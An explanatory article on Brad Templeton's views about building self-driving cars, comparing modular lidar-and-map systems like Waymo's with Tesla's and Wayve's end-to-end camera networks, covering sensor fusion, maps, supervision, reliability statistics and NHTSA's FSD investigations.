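# Brad Templeton on machine-learned and engineered self-driving cars

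## Templeton and the two ways to build a self-driving car

Brad Templeton is a software entrepreneur and writer who worked on Google's early self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. He has written about self-driving cars, which he calls "robocars", for nearly two decades, and much of that writing concerns a dispute over how to build them. Google's team and most others of its generation began by dividing the task among separate programs. One finds obstacles, another works out where the car is, and others predict what people will do and choose a path. The car also carries a detailed stored map and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Tesla and the London company Wayve now train a single neural network to turn sensor data directly into driving. The network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written instructions.

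Templeton started out writing software, founded an early internet company and chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group. He took up self-driving cars in 2007, according to ConnectSafely's podcast interview *Navigating the Future of Self-Driving Cars*. In January 2011 he announced in *Working on Robocars at Google*, a post on his blog Brad Ideas, that he had become a consultant to Google's team, then called Chauffeur. He told readers that he had signed a confidentiality agreement and would sometimes keep quiet about other teams because of the conflict of interest. He left in 2013 and has since written hundreds of articles for his own site and for Forbes. In *Speaking on Robocars*, he says he also worked on the early team at Starship, which makes delivery robots, and advised the chief executives of the robotaxi companies Cruise and Zoox.

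He has ties to both sides and has disclosed most of them himself. He has friends at Waymo, has long known Google's founders and owned Google stock when he listed his interests in 2022. He advised Quanergy, a lidar maker, and The Org's profile *Brad Templeton* lists DeepMap, a mapping company, among the firms he has advised or invested in. On the other side, he owns a Tesla and held Tesla stock. Under a 2020 Brad Ideas post, *Tesla "full" self driving beta is out, I talk about it*, he told a commenter that he had paid $2,000 for FSD, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. EVANNEX's *Robotaxi Rivals*, a retelling of one of his Forbes articles, adds that he once spent an hour urging Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to pursue robotaxis. In January 2022, in Brad Ideas' *I get and review Tesla FSD*, he gave the software an F, wrote that he loved Tesla all the same, and argued that he had no financial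 incentive because he had left Google. His shares in both companies make that a slight overstatement, but his experience is probably a greater worry than his money, because he helped build a car that drove by lidar and map, and people tend to favor methods they have worked on.

### A cyclist and a double-parked van

Suppose a car is driving down a city street at 25 miles an hour, or about 37 feet a second. A double-parked van ahead blocks half the lane. A cyclist has just reached the van's rear bumper and may have to swing out around it.

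A modular pipeline handles this in steps, starting with perception, and each step passes a defined set of data to the next. According to the engineering newsletter ByteByteGo, a camera yields a grid of light and colour without distances, so the software must work out depth from the pattern, whereas lidar measures distance directly and yields a cloud of points in space. From this data the perception software picks out a stationary van and a moving cyclist. Physics Today's *Self-driving cars find their way in the world* describes how a statistical routine such as a Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of each object's position and velocity and corrects it as new readings arrive.

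In *Cameras or Lasers?*, Templeton distinguishes three ways perception can fail. The software may miss a cyclist, which is a false negative, and if it does so for more than a moment, the car may hit them. If it reports a cyclist who isn't there, a false positive, the car brakes for nothing and the driver behind may run into it. The software may also mistake a cyclist for a pedestrian, in which case the car will still avoid them but will have the wrong prediction of where they are likely to go.

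Localization runs alongside perception. GPS, motion sensors and a count of wheel turns give the car's position, but not precisely enough to steer by. The software therefore finds the car's exact position by matching the scene to an HD map, a stored record of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. The map then provides the lane edges and the rules of each lane, including any that the van is hiding. The van itself isn't on the map, so perception has to detect it.

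Prediction uses the cyclist's position and speed to assign probabilities to several futures. The cyclist might swing left, stop behind the van, or squeeze past on the kerb side. Planning then looks for a trajectory, a path with speeds attached, that is safe in all the futures that matter. Here the planner might slow the car to 12 miles an hour and hang back until the cyclist has cleared the van. In older systems, programmers wrote much of the planning step by hand, as rules about how much room to leave a bicycle or when a blocked lane justifies crossing the centre line. Control, the last step, turns the trajectory into steering and braking.

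If the car passes too close to the cyclist, an engineer can open the log and see what each step passed on. Perception may have placed the cyclist three feet too far to the right, or perception may have been correct and prediction gave the swing to the left a probability of 2%. But each record holds only the fields somebody thought to include. A cyclist who glances over their shoulder is probably about to pull out, and if the record has no field for a glance, the planner never gets that information. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, concedes this limitation in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, where he doubts that anyone can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

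End-to-end learning eliminates the list. In February 2016, Templeton rode in an early and extreme example, a car built by comma.ai, the startup of the hacker George Hotz. He described it the next month in Brad Ideas' *comma.ai's neural network car and the hot new technology in robocars*. A neural network took in camera images and produced commands to adjust steering and speed, with only a little conventional control code around it. The comma.ai car only kept its lane, but the same idea can be applied to the street with the van.

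Training works by imitation. People drive the car while it records the camera images and the driver's actions. If *o* is the images at some moment, *a* is the driver's action at that moment, and *f* is the network, whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, *w*, then training searches for the *w* that makes *f*(*o*; *w*) differ as little as possible from *a*, averaged over all the recordings. After each batch of examples, an algorithm works backwards through the network and slightly adjusts every number in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody writes a rule about cyclists, but if the recordings contain plenty of drivers who slowed down behind a bicycle and a stopped van, the trained network will tend to slow down when the images look like that. If the recordings contain nothing similar, the network may do anything, because, as Templeton writes in his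 essay on cameras and lasers, neural networks can't recognize what they have never encountered in some similar form.

An engineer can still inspect the recorded images and commands, run every old recording through a new version of the network, and count the mistakes. Developers can also train the network to produce extra outputs, as Comma.ai did with the positions of other cars. It used lidar during training to establish where those cars were, then drove without it. But the engineer can't find out why the network made a decision. If the car passes too close to the cyclist, there is no faulty line of code to fix, so the team adds more examples of cyclists and vans, retrains the network, and checks that the error has gone. Even if an extra output places the cyclist correctly, that doesn't prove the steering depended on it. Templeton found the approach "both interesting and frightening".

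### Sensors, maps and software

Arguments about Tesla and Waymo often conflate three questions: which sensors the car should carry, whether it should use a detailed map, and how much of its software should come from training. Answering one doesn't settle the others. Templeton pointed out in his Robohub article *LIDAR (lasers) and cameras together* (2017) that neural networks can process lidar and radar data as well as camera images. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of camera systems, builds maps from data that ordinary cars with its equipment send as they drive. Tesla did without lidar and detailed maps well before it moved to end-to-end learning. Understanding AI's *Elon Musk wants to dominate robotaxis* reports that the company still used older techniques for prediction and planning in 2019, and that FSD version 12 was its first end-to-end release.

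| Car | Main sensors when driving | Detailed map? | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's car, about 2010 | Lidar, with little use of cameras | Yes | Mostly conventional code |
| Tesla, about 2019 | Cameras and radar | No | Neural networks for vision, hand-written planning |
| Tesla, FSD version 12 onwards | Cameras | No | End-to-end network |
| Waymo, 2026 | Cameras, lidar and radar | Yes | A few large networks with structured outputs and a separate check |

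People most often get the bottom row wrong. Waymo's cars run on trained models rather than a large set of hand-written rules. Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company once used many small specialized models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to notice when a light turned green, but has moved to fewer, larger ones. Understanding AI describes three main parts. A fast network combines the sensor data and locates each object, so it would handle the cyclist and the van. A slower network, built with Google's Gemini model, interprets the whole scene, which helps when, say, a police officer is waving traffic around a crash. The third part uses both outputs to decide what the car should do. During training, error signals run back through all three parts, so in that sense the system is trained end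 to end. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov argues that "end to end" describes how a system is trained, regardless of how many parts it has.

This makes Waymo's car a hybrid system. Both camps use large learned models, so their disagreement is about whether to keep readable outputs in the middle, such as a list of objects that an engineer can compare with the street, and whether separate software should check the chosen path before the car follows it. Thirumalai says pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. He argues separately for lidar and for maps, and someone could accept any one of the three arguments without the others. He is also talking about his competitors, and Axios observes that the industry standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo.

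### Driving with and without a supervisor

Supervised driving requires a human to watch the road and be ready to take over, while unsupervised driving does not. Tesla's customers must supervise FSD at all times. Waymo's robotaxis carry no driver, and Waymo (2026) reports that they had driven over 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. Tesla also runs a much smaller driverless service, which drove 380,000 miles in its first year, according to a company figure cited by DSHR's Blog (2026).

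An empty driver's seat doesn't prove that a car is unsupervised, since somebody may be watching from an office. Templeton raised this when Tesla first sent out empty cars in Austin, in Brad Ideas' *Tesla Deploys Robotaxis With Nobody In Them. Are They Unsupervised?*. He suspected that Tesla was monitoring them full time, and thought it would be foolish not to. He compared the possible arrangements to a teenager's driving lessons:

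1. A safety driver sits at the wheel, like an instructor with a full set of controls.
2. A safety driver sits in the passenger seat, like an instructor who has a brake and can grab the wheel.
3. A remote supervisor can take over, but the controls are sluggish, so the student must be able to brake and pull over when told.
4. A remote monitor watches closely and can only brake, perhaps with a delay.
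5. A remote adviser sits in the back seat reading, and answers when the student is confused and asks.

Only the last case requires the car to avoid danger on its own from one second to the next. Templeton calls going unsupervised "the biggest and hardest step in making a robocar".

His main reason is that a system that gets 99% of situations right makes 10,000 times as many mistakes as one that gets 99.9999% right, though the two sound close. By the figures he gave in 2022, human drivers have a minor knock every 100,000 miles and a crash that involves the police every 500,000, so a hundred miles without a mistake is almost no evidence that a car drives as well as they do. In a Forbes article of January 2026, excerpted in a forum post titled *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla*, he wrote that people watch a car make 200 perfect drives and conclude that it is nearly ready, when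 it may be 1% of the way. That percentage can be reconstructed from his newer estimate of one minor crash per 150,000 miles or so, which is 20,000 drives of seven or eight miles each, and 200 is a hundredth of that. A run of 200 perfect drives can also be luck, since a car that crashed once in every 200 drives on average would still complete 200 in a row without a crash more than a third of the time.

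Crash statistics from supervised driving describe the car and the human together. If the human grabs the wheel and the car misses a cyclist, no crash is recorded. To learn about the car alone, a team has to count the interventions that were necessary, and Templeton notes that many teams replay each one in a simulator to find out what would have happened otherwise. Supervised driving can therefore supply real evidence, and every serious team has begun with it. Templeton even calls Tesla's paying customers a "fantastic tool" for finding rare situations. But the car should be judged by how often the human had to step in and how bad the result would have been otherwise, which a video of a smooth trip across town can't show.

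Templeton does not object to neural networks in self-driving cars, and he expects lidar and cameras together to beat either alone. In 2016 he thought a car run almost entirely by one network would probably make a workable supervised autopilot. He said it was "less clear" that this was a good path to an unsupervised one, because developers can measure how well such a network performs without knowing why it works. In 2022 he called Tesla's path "the wrong bet from what we know today", though he said it might pay off. The 2016 post is still his fullest known assessment of end-to-end driving, and he is not known to have assessed Wayve's network or the one in FSD version 12 in as much detail.

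## Why Templeton favours lidar and detailed maps

Templeton's case for lidar starts with the danger of missing an obstacle, which can kill somebody, whereas detecting a phantom one is usually a nuisance. In *Cameras or Lasers?*, he wants lasting misses to be as rare as one in many millions. He can more easily tolerate a sensor that occasionally fails completely, because the software can detect the failure, ignore that sensor and pull over using the others.

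The essay is undated, but most of it is probably about nine years old, since it mentions Intel's 2017 purchase of Mobileye and refers to lidars promised for 2018 as still to come. Its description of computer vision is well out of date, so the essay is best read as Templeton's earlier case.

### What lidar adds to a camera

Anything as big as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a car reflects some laser light, so the software can detect it and measure its distance even when it can't identify it. Templeton's rule is that the car stops for anything large blocking the road. In comments under his post *Driving without a map is another example of being cheap* (2018), he estimated that a pedestrian 60 feet from a 64-laser unit would return about 20 points on each of 10 to 15 scan lines, or 200 to 300 points per scan. The unit scans ten times a second, and stray points don't persist from scan to scan.

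Software has to infer distance from camera images. It can compare an object's position in images from two cameras side by side, but the difference shrinks with distance, and Templeton put the useful limit at about 60 metres. It can also use the car's own movement, because nearby objects move across the image faster than distant ones. This works poorly for objects straight ahead, in the car's path, because they hardly move across the image at all. Low sun and dappled shade make distance even harder to infer. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works equally well by day and by night.

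Templeton accepted that cameras might work 99% of the time, but that means one failure in 100, and he wants one in 1,000,000. This is the same 10,000-fold gap as before. If a car meets 100 cyclists a day, it misses about one a day at 99% and one every 27 years at 99.9999%.

He doesn't say whether his percentages refer to cyclists, trips or single camera frames, which matters. A miss that lasts one frame, which he compares to a blink, does no harm. But whatever hid the cyclist in one frame, such as glare, will probably hide them in the next, so a low error rate per frame is weak evidence that the long misses that cause crashes are rare. His percentages make most sense if he is counting whole encounters.

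Templeton's case rests mostly on using lidar and a camera together. He writes that a camera working alone needs to be right 99.99999% of the time. With lidar as well, 99.9% may be enough, because when the camera is wrong one time in a thousand, the car still detects the object and loses only a few seconds slowing down for what turns out to be a bird.

This only works if the software acts on what the lidar detects. In 2018, soon after an Uber test car with lidar had killed a pedestrian, a reader named Anthony argued that the guarantee is gone if false alarms force the software to discount some lidar returns. Templeton replied that developers would have to tune the software for birds, litter and exhaust fumes, but needn't accept the same doubt about anything the size of a person. He also conceded that lidar doesn't help as much with a small pile of debris.

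### A falling price against an unknown date

When Templeton made this case, many teams were using a lidar that cost $75,000, more than most cars. He compared lidar's critics to someone in 1982 who saw a $3,000 five-megabyte disk drive and concluded that disks would never be a cheap way to store data. Electronics get cheaper when factories make them by the million, so he expected lidar's price to fall below $1,000 eventually. He relied partly on manufacturers' promises, including one from Quanergy, which he advised.

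Nobody could make a similar forecast for cameras, because no reliable vision system existed, even a very slow one, and nobody could predict when one would be invented. If a reliable system had existed that needed an hour of supercomputer time for each frame, Templeton noted, one could have estimated when that much computing would become affordable. He therefore argued that a team that wanted a working car soon should build on lidar. If cameras became good enough later, the team could reuse much of its work, whereas a team that relied on cameras would be far behind if they didn't improve in time.

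In the 2018 post, Templeton also calculates that a $5,000 lidar in a taxi that lasts 250,000 miles costs two cents a mile, which hardly matters when removing the driver saves 30 to 90 cents a mile. He acknowledges that the calculation is different for a car sold to the public, where $5,000 of parts can add $10,000 or more to the price.

A reader posting as gwern tried to include the cost of deaths and arrived at about $10 a mile, but he had assumed a fatal crash every million miles. Templeton corrected this to one every 80 million. With that correction and gwern's other assumptions, leaving out $30,000 of equipment saves six cents a mile, while doubling the risk of death costs 12.5 cents. Lidar is still worth its price on these figures, but that depends on the assumption that leaving it out doubles the risk. Templeton cared more about how soon a company's board would hear the safety evidence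 and agree to release the car. He thought lidar would make that happen sooner.

Templeton was right that lidar prices would fall. Fortune (2016) put lidar at about $8,000, and Geo Week News (2019) quoted $250 a unit. Those were different products, so the true fall was less steep than the figures suggest. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) gives a secondhand estimate that a fully equipped Waymo car will soon cost around $60,000, and puts Tesla's cost advantage at about $20,000. Over Templeton's 250,000 miles that is eight cents a mile, which is still small for a taxi but a lot for a private buyer. His forecast for the cars themselves was much less accurate, as he expected the first consumer robocars between 2017 and 2019.

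### Musk's reply, and sensors that disagree

People drive with their eyes, and engineers designed roads, signs and signals for eyes. A self-driving car needs excellent vision even if it has lidar, because lidar can't detect the colour of a traffic light. Once the vision is good enough to find every obstacle and judge its distance, lidar adds nothing, and a company that relied on it has spent years building around a part it doesn't need. This is why Musk called lidar a "crutch that will drive companies to a local maximum", as quoted in Jalopnik's *Why Elon Musk Shouldn't Dismiss Lidar*. A company at a local maximum is like a climber on top of a foothill, who has to go down before climbing the mountain.

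Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI for driving until 2022, added practical reasons, which Templeton lists in *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors* (2022). Engineers must calibrate and maintain every extra sensor, and adapt the software when a supplier changes the part, which takes effort that could go into vision. Karpathy also thought that a large fleet gathering data was worth more than extra sensors on each car, and cheap hardware makes a large fleet possible.

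Templeton agreed that cameras would probably be enough one day, and that other companies might then drop lidar to save money. But he argued that human driving shows only that eyes are enough for a human brain, and computers were much worse than brains at interpreting a scene. He pointed out that aircraft designers didn't copy the flapping wings of birds. While computers were still catching up, he saw little reason not to give cars senses that people lack. That argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, since computers have narrowed the gap in interpreting scenes.

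Musk's most technical objection is that extra sensors make a car less safe. Electrek (2025) reported that in August 2025 he asked which sensor wins if lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras. Templeton had described the same difficulty in his essay. Suppose the camera misses one obstacle in 1,000, the lidar misses one in 10,000, each falsely reports an obstacle once per 100 miles, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only one in ten million but brakes needlessly twice per 100 miles. If it brakes only when both agree, it almost never brakes needlessly, but it misses about 11 obstacles in 10,000, which is more than the camera alone would miss.

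Sensor fusion, the combining of data from several sensors, can avoid this choice. Good systems, Templeton writes, combine the raw data before deciding what is there, and engineers can rely on each sensor for the jobs it does best. The software still has to weigh conflicting evidence, and can weigh it wrongly, but it doesn't simply go with what most of the sensors report. Musk also gave the example that Waymo's cars can't drive on highways, but Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing them on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee at the wheel. Tesla's own experience gives his argument little support either. Templeton says many owners complained of more phantom braking after the company removed radar, though complaints are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

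### Cameras alone in 2026

Templeton thought in 2022 that nobody could say when cameras would be good enough. Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, made a stronger claim in a talk that Electrek reported in August 2026. He granted that cameras can roughly match a human driver and are a reasonable choice for driver assistance. But he said progress with "weak sensing" flattens out too early to produce a driverless car that is much safer than people. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times the effort of the one before, so rapid early progress doesn't reliably predict later progress.

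Dolgov's evidence included a Phoenix dust storm in which the camera image was almost blank while the lidar picked out a pedestrian, and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. He also described a Waymo car that had a branch stuck to it and used its other sensors to get back to the depot. Dolgov chose these examples, and his company has paid for all these sensors. The examples show that such situations happen, but not how often, and they don't show that cameras have stopped improving.

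Tesla carries passengers without lidar. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The service shows that a car can drive without lidar, which Templeton never denied. His bet was about timing, and it has done well, because by his account several other teams already had cars with no safety driver in complex cities in 2022. Tesla's driverless record is still too short to show whether Dolgov's ceiling exists. In January 2026 Templeton conceded that the company's private software could be "almost there", but he is not known to have said whether its driverless cars have changed his mind about lidar.

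The most direct evidence against relying on cameras comes from Tesla's supervised cars. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating four crashes that happened in poor visibility with FSD on. By March 2026, when the agency published *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it had identified nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to recognize common conditions that were impairing the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's replies included crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, the kind of miss Templeton worries about.

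NHTSA then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall but is not a finding of a defect. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and will also examine six more recent incidents. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also says that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, NHTSA asked for the tests behind that technique and for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", though the title proves little without the contents.

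Nine crashes among millions of cars don't give a crash rate, and Tesla's labelling problems may have hidden others. NHTSA also hasn't compared FSD with lidar cars, or with people driving in the same fog. The alleged defect is that the software doesn't detect when the cameras can't see, and so doesn't warn the driver, which is narrower than a general failure of cameras. That failure would be more serious in a driverless car, since there is nobody to warn.

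These crashes make a stronger case for radar than for lidar in fog. Templeton writes that radar works through fog when all the optical sensors fail, though with coarse detail. He adds that most car radars ignore stationary objects because they can't reliably distinguish a stalled car from a roadside sign. In 2019, Musk argued, as quoted by Geo Week News, that a car sending out its own signal should use a wavelength that penetrates obstructions, like radar, but Tesla began removing radar two years later.

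### Maps as memory

Templeton argues that a car that can drive without a map can also make one. To drive down an unfamiliar street, it must work out where the lanes run, which signal governs each lane and where the kerbs are. If it saves the answers, the next car has a map. In *Many different approaches to Robocar Mapping* (2017), he thought it seemed crazy to throw that knowledge away. A mapping team can also combine views from several lanes, use as much computing time as it likes and have a person correct the result, while a car on the road has to interpret the street in a fraction of a second.

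In comments under *Tesla also dismisses high-precision maps, again in disagreement with most teams* (2019), Templeton gave examples of how a detailed map helps a car. If the car's cameras detect three green lights and a red one, the map can show that the red light applies only to the left-turn lane. At a highway exit, the map shows that the painted lines mark the off-ramp and not a new lane. The car can also work out how deep a puddle is, because the map records the shape of the road underneath.

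Templeton's work for DeepMap gave him a stake in the question. In 2021 he disclosed in *Here be Dragons* that the company was paying him and had invited him to write posts for it. He said he held his opinions before the company paid him, and his earlier posts support this.

Musk has called detailed maps a "really bad idea" that makes a system "extremely brittle", according to 9to5Google. A road crew can move a lane overnight, which causes trouble for a car that depends on the old one. The maps are also expensive. Contrary Research reported in 2025 that mapping a new city can take companies like Waymo months and that the maps need continual updates, while Tesla says its software needs no such maps. A 2023 Nikkei report, which a user called firsttruck copied to a Tesla owners' forum, said that Huawei was abandoning high-definition maps in its self-driving cars because they cost too much.

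Templeton answers the first objection by arguing that a detailed map makes a changed road obvious, and that the change surprises only the first car to arrive. That car reports it, and empty cars behind it can take another route. The first car still needs some ability to drive without a correct map, but that ability can be less reliable because the car will rarely use it. If the map is wrong on one mile in 10,000, and the car is 100 times as dangerous there, its overall risk rises by only about 1%. The argument fails if the car doesn't notice the change, or if changes are much more common than he assumes.

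Templeton told the map company HERE in a 2015 interview, *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, that mapping a road is much cheaper than building or even painting it, and that somebody will pay to map a road if enough people want to use it. This argument is convincing for a city taxi service but less so for Tesla, whose customers expect to drive anywhere. But Tesla is also best placed to reduce the cost, because its customers' cars already travel those roads with cameras running. Templeton found it ironic that Karpathy praised the value of a huge fleet but rejected the maps that fleet could keep up to date.

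The difference is smaller in practice than Musk makes it sound. In a December 2020 comment, Templeton said that Tesla did build a map from its cars' data, though a more abstract one without the exact position of everything. In 2019, he had noticed that the teams feeding sensor data straight into a network that chose the car's path were generally also the ones trying to drive without a map. Waymo has since trained its planning software too, but has kept its maps.

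## The case for end-to-end learning, and Templeton's answer

When Alex Kendall started Wayve in 2017, developers of self-driving cars usually split the task into parts and wrote much of each part by hand. Kendall wanted one network to learn all of it. Musk wasn't convinced by the idea when he first heard of it, according to Fortune (2025), and Tesla kept building separate modules. In early 2024, Tesla switched to something close to what Kendall had proposed.

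### What rules leave out

Kendall mainly argues that nobody can tell a car in advance how to behave in every situation, because, as he told Fortune (2026), every drive brings something different. A programmer can write rules for a cyclist passing a double-parked van, but it might also be raining, the van's door might be open, or the cyclist might be carrying a ladder. Twenty such details, each present or absent, can combine in more than a million ways. Programmers don't need a rule for every combination, since most details don't affect one another, but they have to know which ones do. A network trained on enough examples can often respond reasonably to a combination that lies between the ones in its recordings.

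Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, adds that human judgment is hard to write as code. In a talk quoted by Understanding AI, he said Tesla had kept its modules separate because they were much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". One example is how long the car should wait behind the cyclist before crossing the centre line. Most drivers would wait longer on a quiet street than with a bus behind them, and wouldn't wait at all if the cyclist waved them on. To code this, an engineer has to assign a weight to each second of delay and each foot of clearance, and weights that work on one street can make the car timid or rude on the next. Recordings of human driving already include these trade-offs.

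Separate modules also lose information, such as the cyclist's glance over the shoulder, when one passes its results to the next. A network trained as a whole can use any detail in the image that helps it drive, even if no engineer thought of it. Dolgov accepts this point, so Waymo and its rivals no longer disagree about it.

Finally, a general driver should be able to move to a new city without waiting for a new map. Wayve (2026) says its cars drove in more than 500 cities in one year "zero-shot", meaning without first training on data from each city. Kendall's business depends on this, because he sells software to carmakers whose customers will drive wherever they like. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he said building a separate network for each application would overload the company.

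The figure of 500 cities comes from a funding announcement and doesn't show how often a safety driver took over. Tech Brew's *UK-based self-driving startup Wayve takes its tech on the road* (2025) describes a demonstration ride in Detroit on which the safety driver took over after a construction worker gestured to the car about how to proceed. One ride proves little, but this one is awkward for Wayve because learning should supply skills that rules can't, such as reading a gesture.

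Maps haven't stopped Waymo from expanding either. By Templeton's count in *Robocars 2025 In Review*, it had unsupervised cars in ten cities by the end of 2025. He predicts that Tesla will find expansion harder than it thinks, even with a car that works. He writes that adding a city was trivial for Uber by comparison, and Uber still isn't in every city after 17 years. Some of the work of launching robotaxis in a city is presumably setting up depots and chargers and getting permits, which a better neural network wouldn't remove.

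### Version 12, and Wayve in London

Tesla's older software found the lanes, signals and other vehicles, then applied rules such as stopping at a red light and staying between the lane markers. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), engineers wrote and updated hundreds of thousands of lines of C++ code to apply those rules to complicated situations. Tesla didn't plan to discard these rules all at once. Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, told Isaacson that the car would choose its path by "also relying on" a network that had learned from millions of examples of human driving.

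Version 12 went further, replacing more than 300,000 lines of C++ for city driving with a single network trained on millions of video clips, according to Sanchez in *Tesla rolls out FSD v12 beta*. Highway driving stayed on the old code until the end of September 2024, Fortune (2025) reported. Musk had praised "exponential" improvement in the software, but Fortune pointed out that the older highway figures included versions from before the switch, and that improvement looked much more linear if the count began after it. That undercuts Musk's claim about the pace, but it also suggests that the switch itself made highway driving noticeably better.

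Musk thinks the network that replaced the rules still needs more training. In January 2026 he wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because "reality has a super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) put the total for FSD at nearly 7.3 billion. Tesla was still well short of Musk's figure on January 22, when it began giving rides in Austin with no safety monitor in the car. It used what Elluswamy called "a few" vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Either Musk meant the 10 billion miles to apply to a much wider release, or he didn't mean the figure very precisely.

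Wayve's service is at an earlier stage. Transport for London licensed 15 Wayve cars for use with Uber, and over 100,000 people registered for rides, according to the OECD's *Uber and Wayve Launch Licensed Self-Driving Robotaxis in London* (2026). The rides began in late summer 2026. IoT Insider reports that Uber may match customers who order certain ordinary services with a Wayve-driven Ford Mustang Mach-E at no extra cost, and that a trained, licensed driver stays in the car to supervise. By the definition in Templeton's 2025 review, a car with a full-time supervisor is "a test project or prototype" and not a robotaxi. That would cover the London service, though any writing by him about Wayve is hard to find.

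### What Templeton has said about FSD

Templeton's first long assessment of FSD on city streets dates from October 2020, when Tesla released it to a small group of customers. On Brad Ideas, he judged the system slightly better than what Google's car had demonstrated in 2010. He credited Tesla with doing this using cameras and minimal maps, where Google had relied on lidar and detailed maps, and noted that neural network vision had "exploded in capability" since 2010. The Forbes version ran under a headline calling FSD 99.9% there, with just 1,000 times further to go. He explained that 99.9% stood for a car that seems to work most of the time and was not a calculated figure.

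In one example of the remainder, captured on a customer's video, a car turning left onto a divided road misjudged the divider's position and headed for the oncoming lanes until the driver took over. Templeton blamed the lack of a stored map.

He told a commenter that he and many others believed Tesla would "have to change their approach" to get a self-driving car. Tesla did, but by adding more learning, not lidar or the detailed maps he had recommended. The 2020 car and the one he gave an F in January 2022 both used networks mainly for vision and hand-written code for planning. A month later, Templeton (2022) posted an update on version 10.9 with a title that mentions three interventions to prevent crashes at one intersection. We can't infer from any of this what he would say of a car driven by a single network. Some of the faults he found may have come from the code that version 12 removed.

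In his 2020 post, Templeton also suggested that Waymo might have taken two years to get a thousandth of the way and ten more to be almost there, since teams speed up as they grow and get better tools. Tesla was at about the first of those points in October 2020, and it carried passengers in cars with nobody in the front seats five years and three months later, about half the time he suggested for Waymo. The comparison overstates Tesla's progress, because Tesla used only a few cars in one city and could draw on a decade of advances across the field, including better chips and networks. Even so, that progress is hard to reconcile with the idea that Tesla's approach was a dead end, though Templeton himself had said only that it was a bad bet.

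The objection that applies most directly to version 12 comes from Templeton's older essay on cameras and lasers. It described robots that people had guided through some terrain and that then learned to move through similar places. He called the work exciting but thought the extreme accuracy a robocar needs was still some distance away. The essay's warning about things a network has never seen has less force now, because far larger training sets leave fewer things wholly unfamiliar. A model that has also learned from text and pictures may recognize a fallen power line even if it was trained on no driving clips of one. But rare situations still occur, and Musk's "super long tail" refers to the same difficulty.

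Templeton has become less critical of FSD as a supervised product. In his 2025 review he wrote that Tesla, after years of "highly misleading" data, had released more usable numbers. They suggest that driving with supervised FSD is no more dangerous on city streets than driving without it. That is much better than an F, but it describes the car and its human supervisor together. He doesn't say whether he credits end-to-end learning for the change, and the review doesn't discuss version 12's design.

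He remained doubtful about the next step, unsupervised driving. Templeton (2025), in *Tesla Earnings Call Offers Self Driving Updates, Similar Predictions*, called Tesla's forecast that it would go unsupervised within 2.3 months its boldest yet, and added that the company might greatly limit the streets its cars drive on to meet it. Tesla missed the date by about three weeks, which is very close compared with its past forecasts.

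### How a car that copies people goes wrong

Understanding AI's *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis* covers more than 16 hours of driving from the summer of 2025, filmed by Tesla enthusiasts. The cars did better than the reviewer expected, though he thought Tesla still had a lot of work to do. Sixteen hours at 20 miles an hour is 320 miles, and a car trained by imitation learning can drive well for many more miles than that before it fails badly.

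Good drivers keep to the middle of the lane, so nearly all the recorded examples start from there. If the network steers slightly wrong and ends up a foot too close to a parked van, it has few examples of what to do from that position, so its next decision is more likely to be wrong. A second error takes the car somewhere even less familiar. The network's mistakes had no effect on the next image in training, because a human driver was steering, but on the road its own steering determines what the cameras record next.

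A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the network makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a million wrong in familiar situations. A 20-minute drive takes 12,000 decisions. If the car recovers immediately from every mistake, it makes an average of 0.012 bad decisions per drive. If it never recovers, it still completes almost 99 drives in 100 without a mistake. But in the other drives, the first mistake comes about halfway through on average, and the 6,000 or so decisions after it are bad too. This raises the average across all drives to 72 bad decisions per drive.

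With an error rate of ε and a drive of *T* decisions, the two averages are roughly ε*T* and ε*T*²/2, so doubling the drive's length doubles the first and quadruples the second. Real cars fall between the two, since they usually correct small errors, and a person or a crash would end a very bad drive early. A passenger on a drive that went well couldn't tell which kind of car they were in.

Developers can add recordings that start from mistakes. They can let the network drive, have a person correct it, and train on the corrections. Such corrections are probably one of the most valuable things Tesla gets from its customers, because when a driver takes over, Tesla can get a recording of a situation the network created and how the driver got out of it. That recording would add much more than another thousand miles of smooth highway driving.

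Simulation lets the network make mistakes without hurting anyone. Developers can rebuild the street in software and run the scene thousands of times, with the cyclist swinging out earlier or later and the car starting too close to the van. The network drives the simulated car, so each run continues from wherever its last decision put the car.

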